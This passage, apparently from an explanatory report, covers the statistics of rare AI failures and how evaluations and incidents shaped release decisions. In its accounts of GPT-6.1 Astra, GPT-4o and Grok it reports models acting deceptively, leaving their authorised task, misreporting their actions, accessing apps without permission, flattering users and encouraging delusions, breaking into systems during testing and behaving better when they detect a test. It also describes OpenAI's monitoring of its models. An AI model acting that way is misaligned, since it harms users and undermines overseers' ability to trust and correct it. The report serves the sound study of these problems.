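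Repeats do add something when the chatbot's answers vary. A standard correction, the design effect, uses the correlation between answers to the same question (ρ). This is 0 if each repeat is as informative as a new question and 1 if all the repeats turn out alike. With m repeats per question:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective trials out of 10,000 | Upper bound after a clean test |
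|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a weak correlation makes the bound 11 times as high. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide and recommends statistical models that represent the dependence directly. Benchmarks can have the same problem even when no prompt is repeated, because they often contain many versions of the same request.

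Asking each question only once can miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Counting only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The two models had looked equally safe because most of their failures were too rare to appear in one answer. A good test therefore needs many different questions and some repeats of each.

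#### Error bars for related questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to account for related questions when a test does contain failures. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if testers drew a new set of questions. The ordinary formula treats every question as independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

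clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

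DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error, which accounts for questions sharing a passage, was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions would. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%. Testers can't determine the size of the correction from the number of questions alone.

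Clustered standard errors don't work for a clean record. If all the scores are the same, each one equals the average, so the formula gives an error bar of zero and makes the result look certain. Testers who found no failures need to use the rule of three with a value of ρ, either taken from an earlier test that had failures or guessed cautiously.

### Attackers, unfamiliar questions and persistent agents

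A chatbot could fail much more often in use than in a random test, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past its safeguards, the test will probably miss it, but anyone who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online.

Developers hire experts to search for such prompts first, but Kaur points out that these searches contain fewer trials than they seem to. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each building on the last response, has run one trial. If five independent teams all fail to break a chatbot, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a sixth such team would succeed is still 45%.

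A skilled team's failure to break a model can nevertheless be good evidence that the model is acceptable, if the developer knows how often the team breaks other models, both unsafe and acceptable. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. If the team can instead break 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe models, developers need to let it attack a model that they know is unsafe. Kaur says they almost never report the result.

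Even a million independent trials may not cover the questions that real users ask. If 5% of the medical chatbot's users write in a language missing from the test, and the chatbot always gives them a dangerous dose, its overall failure rate is at least 5%, no matter how many trials it passed. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of ordinary user queries. The rule also fails if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

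Agents raise a different problem because they can try again after failing. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, developers often divide the task into stages and test each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers four stages with ten failed runs at each. This record can support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task. The claim holds for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

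Saving progress can make an agent much more likely to finish a task with several stages. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each stage and needs four successes in a row, it has about a 1% chance of finishing in 100 attempts. If it can save its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance is 99%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that each stage is no easier in real use than in the test, and a clean record can't confirm that assumption.

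### What no reports can rule out

The same calculation works for incident records, with one change. The chance that one use of a system produces a report is the reporting probability multiplied by the harm rate, or r × h. After n uses without a report, the rule of three limits r × h to 3/n, so:

**upper bound on h ≈ 3/(rn)**

A hospital might find no reports of overdoses after 10 million conversations about doses:

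| Reporting probability (r) | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful events this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 per million | 3 |
| 50% | 0.6 per million | 6 |
| 1% | 30 per million | 300 |
| 0.03% | 1,000 per million | 10,000 |

The last column is 3/r, so it doesn't depend on the number of conversations. At a reporting probability of 1%, an empty record is compatible with about 300 overdoses, whether the chatbot has had a million conversations or a billion. More conversations lower the bound on the rate of harm but not on the number of people harmed. The 0.03% in the last row is the reporting probability from the earlier invented example of biased hiring software.

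The hospital seldom knows r, because estimating it takes a second count of the same harm that doesn't rely on reports. Nobody has such a count for people who take a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, so any guess from 1% to 50% may seem reasonable, and the bound changes 50-fold across that range.

The hospital can't safely use a reporting rate r from another kind of harm or another year, because r varies so much. A single fault can also leave many harms unreported. If the chatbot gives plausible but wrong doses, perhaps none of the patients will connect their illness with it. The table's figure of 300 events assumes that each victim has an independent chance of being noticed, so a fault like this could harm many more people without producing a report.

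### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Developers can learn more from a clean test if they record how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by estimating the probability that the model's answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour, either by asking the query many times or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. It then measures how this probability rises among the riskiest queries and extends the pattern to a larger number of queries. Engineers use similar methods to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

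The main assumption is a power law: each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries:

| Queries | Chance of failure on the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% | Forecast |
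| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. The actual method applies a transformation that turns the power law into a straight line, then fits that line to the ten riskiest queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

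The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but a small probability matters when millions of people ask similar questions.

Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one exact answer because this takes little compute. But a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. They also assumed that users' queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers wouldn't adapt. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

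Angell and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. An answer that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give as the original would count as a thousandth of an answer. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital couldn't use it on most commercial chatbots.

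They then applied extreme value theory to 7,725 rewordings of the StrongREJECT requests, using 30% of them to forecast the worst risk among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but this was an easy test because the remaining group was little more than twice as large and contained rewordings of the same requests. Ordinary rewording of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

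The method did worse on prompts written by people. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

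Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast can fail if the trend among the riskiest queries changes, or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the others. A kind that makes up one in 5,000 queries has an 82% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000, but would appear about 200 times in a million conversations. No calculation based on the other queries can show how the chatbot would answer it.

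Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the trend in smaller tests, instead of changing the forecasting method. In an artificial game where users tried to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But they warn that training a model on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, as Google's mistaken penalty did.

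### One failure against many clean trials

A single confirmed case of the chatbot recommending a fatal dose disproves the claim that this can't happen, but clean trials can't prove the claim, however many are run. After n clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is always above zero.

A reported failure disproves the claim that a chatbot cannot fail in that way only if the report is genuine. If investigators confirm every genuine case and one in 50 false ones, a confirmed case multiplies by 50 the odds that the chatbot can fail in that way. An unverified screenshot might hardly change those odds. If the developer then fixes the fault, the case disproves the claim only for the old version.

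One failure adds much less to an estimate of how often the chatbot fails. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely at first, the average estimate after s failures in n trials is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

After 10,000 clean trials, the estimated failure rate is about 1 per 10,000, with a 95% upper limit of 3 per 10,000. If one of the trials had failed, the estimate would double to 2 per 10,000 and the upper limit would rise to 4.7, but the rate would still appear to be low.

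The result depends on the starting belief, or prior. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates close to 0% and 100%. The analyst could also use results from a previous version of the chatbot. With 20 failures in 100,000 earlier trials, treated as fully relevant, the estimates are:

| Starting belief | Estimate after no failures in 10,000 | Estimate after one failure in 10,000 |
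|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1.0 per 10,000 | 2.0 per 10,000 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 per 10,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 |
| Earlier version's results | 1.8 per 10,000 | 1.9 per 10,000 |

The same failure triples one estimate but barely changes another. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns against treating a 95% upper limit as the best estimate, since "it is better to be candid than conservative". For the medical chatbot, that means planning around the full range of plausible failure rates instead of assuming 30,000 failures a day.

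Even a test with one failure can be evidence that a model is safe. Kaur compares a model that fails on 1% of prompts with one that fails on 0.5%. In a test of 520 prompts, the first should fail about five times and the second two or three times. A single failure is about seven times as likely with the safer model, and a clean result about 14 times as likely. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure slightly favours the more dangerous model, and a clean result favours the safer one even more weakly.

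How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who considers the two failure rates equally likely and treats a wrong approval as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the regulator would need a clean test of 915 independent prompts to approve the model. If they were 0.01% and 0.005%, the test would need about 92,000 prompts.

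## How has this evidence been used in actual release and withdrawal decisions?

Evaluations have usually led to changes in the safeguards around a new AI model and have only occasionally stopped its release. Incidents have led to most of the well-known withdrawals, often because one failure was too public to ignore. Unlike Kaur's hypothetical regulator, the people who made these decisions rarely explain how they weighed the risk of a wrong approval against that of an unnecessary delay.

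### From a test result to a release

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities call for stricter safeguards, what those safeguards are, and who decides whether they are good enough. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so a medical chatbot that gave wrong doses wouldn't reach any of their thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025.

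| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | The model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a chemical or biological weapon | "High": the model could make an existing route to severe harm easier. "Critical": it could open a new one | The model could give serious help with high-impact cyberattacks |
| What the developer must do | Keep filters that block weapons advice, search for ways around them, and protect the model from theft | High: add safeguards before release. Critical: add them during development too | Write a structured argument that the risk is acceptable before release |
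| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| If the result is unclear | Staff must argue that the risk is low; a lack of proof of danger isn't enough | The advisory group can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards | An "alert threshold", set below the real one, prompts an early response |

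The last row matters because unclear results are common. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. An ambiguous result therefore counts in favour of more safeguards. Google's alert threshold has a similar effect. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not, in Google's judgement, the threshold itself. Google released the model and sped up its work on safeguards.

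The final assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a qualitative judgement that a hidden, severe and pervasive flaw in the aims of the company's models is "very unlikely". One of the limitations listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

#### How firmly the frameworks bind

These frameworks are largely voluntary, and companies rewrite them. Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

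Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't yet show that it has contained the risk. In the other, all its competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

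The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports a similar escape clause that lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

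Under Anthropic's policy, if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the risk report also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. But Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

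### When tests couldn't rule out a risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its "ASL-3" protections, which it had never applied to a model before. In one trial, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for these protections, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it.

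The decision followed the policy and placed little burden on Anthropic. The company added filters for weapons-related conversations, tightened security, and went ahead with the launch. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the extra protections.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also made its standard slightly easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft, from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters rather than from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing shows how much control a developer has over the standard it must meet.

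On 7 August 2026, before it had firm results, OpenAI began treating its unreleased Astra model as possibly reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Early evidence suggested that Astra might reach that threshold, and OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face during testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' activity. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

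By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level slowed the release and changed its terms, but OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, with stronger safeguards.

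The Astra case is also the clearest example here of an incident and an evaluation complementing each other. The tests indicated what the model might be able to do, and the breach showed that OpenAI's existing controls could fail to contain such a model.

### The GPT-4o update

In May 2025 OpenAI described the evidence it had in April about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, so they had no score to support their concern.

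OpenAI released the update, and within days users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas and encouraging people's delusions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and later said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor test of safety because it measured whether people liked the answers. People tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery probably improved the result. Releasing the model also served a commercial interest. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

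Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems in a model block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the numbers looked good. Withdrawing the update was easy because the company still had the old version and could switch everyone back in about a day. A hospital that had replaced its nurses' telephone line with a chatbot could not reverse that decision as quickly.

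### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and suspended Grok's text replies on X. Four days later xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. The change included instructions to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok answered, some of which were extremist.

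xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault. If so, a safety test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem, because the danger came from the instructions. The company had also had a warning. In May, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised stricter review of such changes.

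The July incident stopped one feature for a few days but did not delay xAI's next product, Grok 4, which launched the day after the posts. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for publishing no safety report with the model, and xAI released one in August.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic gave it to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain critical software, for defensive work. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

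Anthropic's written policy did not require this choice, as the company said at the time. Version 3.4 of the policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their users or developers, and the automation of research. Anthropic therefore chose the most restrictive release in this group of cases at its own discretion, and a different management could have decided otherwise without breaking any published rule.

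OpenAI went further in September 2026 by cancelling a release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

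This was regression testing, so OpenAI could act on the results without predicting how often users would lose data or money. The company also seems to have kept its 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch.

However, OpenAI probably gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before, so customers who wanted a powerful model already had one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

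In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same executives answer for safety and for revenue, and no outside body could have stopped them from releasing Astra 6.1.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has since applied a broader restriction. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a halt to AI development. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of new models, but it does less to prevent accidents inside the company, such as a model breaking out of a test.

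### Regulators

Regulators have mostly acted after a specific failure. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. It maintained that it had complied with the law.

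California's suspension of Cruise was far more damaging to the company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

The regulator gave two main reasons. It considered the cars unsafe, and it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what happened after the first impact.

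Cruise had published comparisons in which its cars crashed less often than human drivers, but it still lost its permits. A low average crash rate doesn't show that a car will respond sensibly to a person trapped underneath it. The regulator also depended on Cruise for much of its evidence, so a loss of trust in the company made its favourable figures less credible too. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

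Waymo's recall in December 2025 was a milder response. Since August, the school district's bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed a bus that had stopped for children. Nobody was hurt. After federal regulators opened an investigation, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars by updating their software while the service continued.

Waymo pointed out that its cars had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, but accepted that their behaviour around buses still had to improve. The overall crash rate helps a city decide whether to allow robotaxis, while a cluster of near misses can reveal a fault that needs fixing before it injures a child. The cameras also raised the reporting probability (r) for this fault to nearly 100% on the buses that had them. They kept recording violations after the fix, so the district could see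 that the fix had not fully worked.

### Insurers

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

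Insurers can usually cope with one very large claim, but they worry more about thousands of claims at once, because so many businesses rely on the same few models. If a faulty update made a medical chatbot recommend the wrong dose in 500 hospitals, all 500 might claim in the same week. Even complete counts of past incidents are little help in estimating the risk of such an event, because it may not have happened yet.

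An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous. It mainly shows that the insurer can't set a price, and other insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. But an exclusion can change a hospital's decision, because the hospital would have to pay for any injuries the chatbot caused. It might want a pharmacist to check the chatbot's advice even if it expected few errors.

### What organisations do after an incident

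These well-known cases are unusual. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor, using one news article per entry. A language model found responses by companies, courts, regulators or other parties in 6,902 of the articles and sorted these responses into 32 types.

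The ranges below show how the three databases differ. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one incident can lead to several responses.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34–45% |
| An investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system, or limiting its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation and other financial or commercial measures | 13–16% |
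| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

If we include articles that reported no response, only about 14–18% of entries mention a restriction or withdrawal, and some of those measures were mild. For example, one entry counts because OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and change how it answered personal questions. The researchers' guidelines separate restrictions from other responses more strictly, but the language model received only the names of the response types.

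The figures probably exaggerate the role of lawyers and regulators, because lawsuits and fines make news, while a developer may retrain a model or change a filter without announcing it. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their results describe only publicly reported responses. Denial is probably more common than 3–4% too, since a company that stays silent gives journalists little to report.

For each incident in the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first linked report, which may have appeared before a company withdrew its product or a victim sued. Some of the recorded responses also belong to a different case. In the entry on a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing his sons, the restriction described in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

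The figures also don't show whether a response worked. The news site CNET paused its AI-written articles in early 2023 after finding errors, and eventually corrected more than half of the articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the AI tool again. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund until a tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812. Popchanovska and colleagues leave the question of which responses prevent repeat incidents to future research.

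### Why some warnings worked

A warning has had more influence when someone could express it as a failed test. GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse than its predecessor, so its defenders would have had to explain the scores away. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression that something was wrong, and a favourable user trial outweighed it. Measurements help safety staff win arguments, but a developer that requires them will tend to overlook harms that are hard to measure, including the new kinds of failure that experienced testers are best placed to notice.

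After release, the visibility of failures mattered more than their frequency. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, and Cruise's accident had a victim, a video and an obvious connection to the software. The public explanations for these withdrawals don't rely on a harm rate or a count from an incident database. Withdrawing a system without such figures is reasonable when the failure is severe and stopping the system causes little disruption. But this approach provides no similar trigger for withdrawal when the harm is slow and scattered, as with biased hiring scores.

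Commercial interests also explain part of the pattern. Opus 4's extra safeguards did not delay its launch, and OpenAI had other new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1. A sceptic could conclude that companies are cautious when caution does little harm to their business. OpenAI's pause in August is evidence against the strongest form of this view, because the company says the new security work brought great cost and delays to its research. But the pause followed a breach that had already drawn the attention of state officials and Congress, so OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to act.

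Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" but believes a company can counter it by setting an example that rivals feel pressure to follow. Anthropic's policy makes some of the company's promises depend on what competitors do, which suggests less confidence in unilateral restraint. Amodei now wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

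Developers have used their discretion to be more cautious than the rules required with Mythos Preview, and less cautious than the testers wanted with GPT-4o. They also decide who does the assessing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assesses catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still exists and that research leaders for each type of risk report to the head of safety. Outsiders have little way to tell whether the change weakened the assessments.

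### The decisions nobody hears about

All these cases became public because something went visibly wrong or because a company chose to announce its caution. Most release decisions do not become public in these ways, and including them could reverse the conclusion that these cases seem to support.

Suppose that testers have doubts about 100 planned releases. The developers hold back 20 and go ahead with the other 80. Of those 80, 60 do no serious harm, 12 do serious harm that nobody traces to the model, and 8 fail publicly. The developers announce 5 of the 20 cancellations. The public therefore hears of 13 decisions, 5 cancellations and 8 releases, and all 8 releases ended badly. Only a quarter of the 80 releases did serious harm, though, and in more than half of those cases nobody traced the harm to the model.

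Cancellations are particularly hard to judge. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done with millions of users, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether it was right to hold the model back. Developers could make their judgement easier to check by recording every serious doubt before a release, along with the decision, and reporting a year later how the released models had behaved. The record would include false alarms and unpublicised failures, which no incident database or launch announcement now provides.

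## How can incident records and evaluations be combined in one decision?

A decision-maker can combine evaluations and incident records by splitting the harm rate into the chance of a failure and the chance that a failure causes harm. Evaluations can estimate the chance of a failure, but estimating the chance that it causes harm requires incident records that show what happened to people afterward. These records are usually so poor that the second estimate remains a guess.

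### Splitting the harm rate

The chance that a failure causes harm depends as much on the setting as on the system. If a chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, that advice is less dangerous in a clinic, where a nurse may overhear, than when the patient is home alone at night.

Srivastava and Sah build on this split in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, adding the severity of the harm:

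expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. In the paper's invented example, a lender's software makes a mistake on 3% of applications, and a mistake that gets through costs $50,000 on average. If 85% of mistakes get through, the expected loss is $1,275 per application. If human reviewers cut that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225, even though the software is no more accurate.

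Each term needs different data:

| Term | Data it needs | Where a hospital could get them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | Errors among a known number of cases, including errors caught in time | Realistic tests, audits of conversations |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | What happened after each failure, and how quickly anyone could step in | Follow-up of patients, deliberate tests of safeguards |
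| Severity | The size of the injury or loss | Medical records, incident reports |

Deliberate tests of safeguards need more cases than people might expect. In an example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, so the safeguard seems to cut the chance that a failure causes harm by 96%. But comparing the high end of the confidence interval with the safeguard to the low end of the interval without it supports a cut of only 59%.

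The framework is theoretical, and parts of it fit a chatbot badly. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm is certain once someone carries out a faulty instruction, but a patient who follows bad advice may recover anyway. They also infer from Knight Capital's single loss of $440 million that its software release had a 98% chance of failing, but one loss can't establish a probability.

#### Updating on selective records

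The framework is Bayesian, so a hospital can start from a guess. Suppose it guesses that 5% of its chatbot's failures cause harm, and gives this guess as much weight as observing 20 patients, one of whom was harmed. It then investigates 20 failures, traces 12 of the patients, and finds that one was harmed. The updated estimate is (1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 12), or about 6%.

This calculation leaves out the eight patients the hospital couldn't trace, who may have been the sickest. Srivastava and Sah recommend Manski bounds, for which the analyst assumes first the best outcome for every missing patient and then the worst. If none of the eight came to harm, the rate among the 20 failures is 5%, and if all of them did, it is 45%. The bounds would be far wider for a public incident database, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

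They also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a pattern. If incident data showed three times the risk of harm in highly automated systems, a hidden factor would need to raise both automation and harm about 5.4-fold to account for it. The E-value helps when highly automated systems differ from others in other ways, but it doesn't correct for missing reports. The AI Incident Database doesn't record the level of automation, so nobody can yet run this comparison on its entries.

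### A worked case

Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot that tells people how urgently they need care. It would handle 200,000 conversations a month, 1% of them with someone who needs urgent care. In a test on 500 realistic urgent cases, the chatbot misses three, meaning it tells those patients to wait. The miss rate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%. The hospital guesses that between 1% and 20% of misses cause harm.

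| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent conversations a month | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share missed | 0.12% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Misses a month | 2 | 12 | 35 |
| Chance that a miss causes harm | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| People harmed a month | 0.02 | 0.6 | 7 |

The chatbot might harm as few as one person every few years or as many as seven a month. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires two estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

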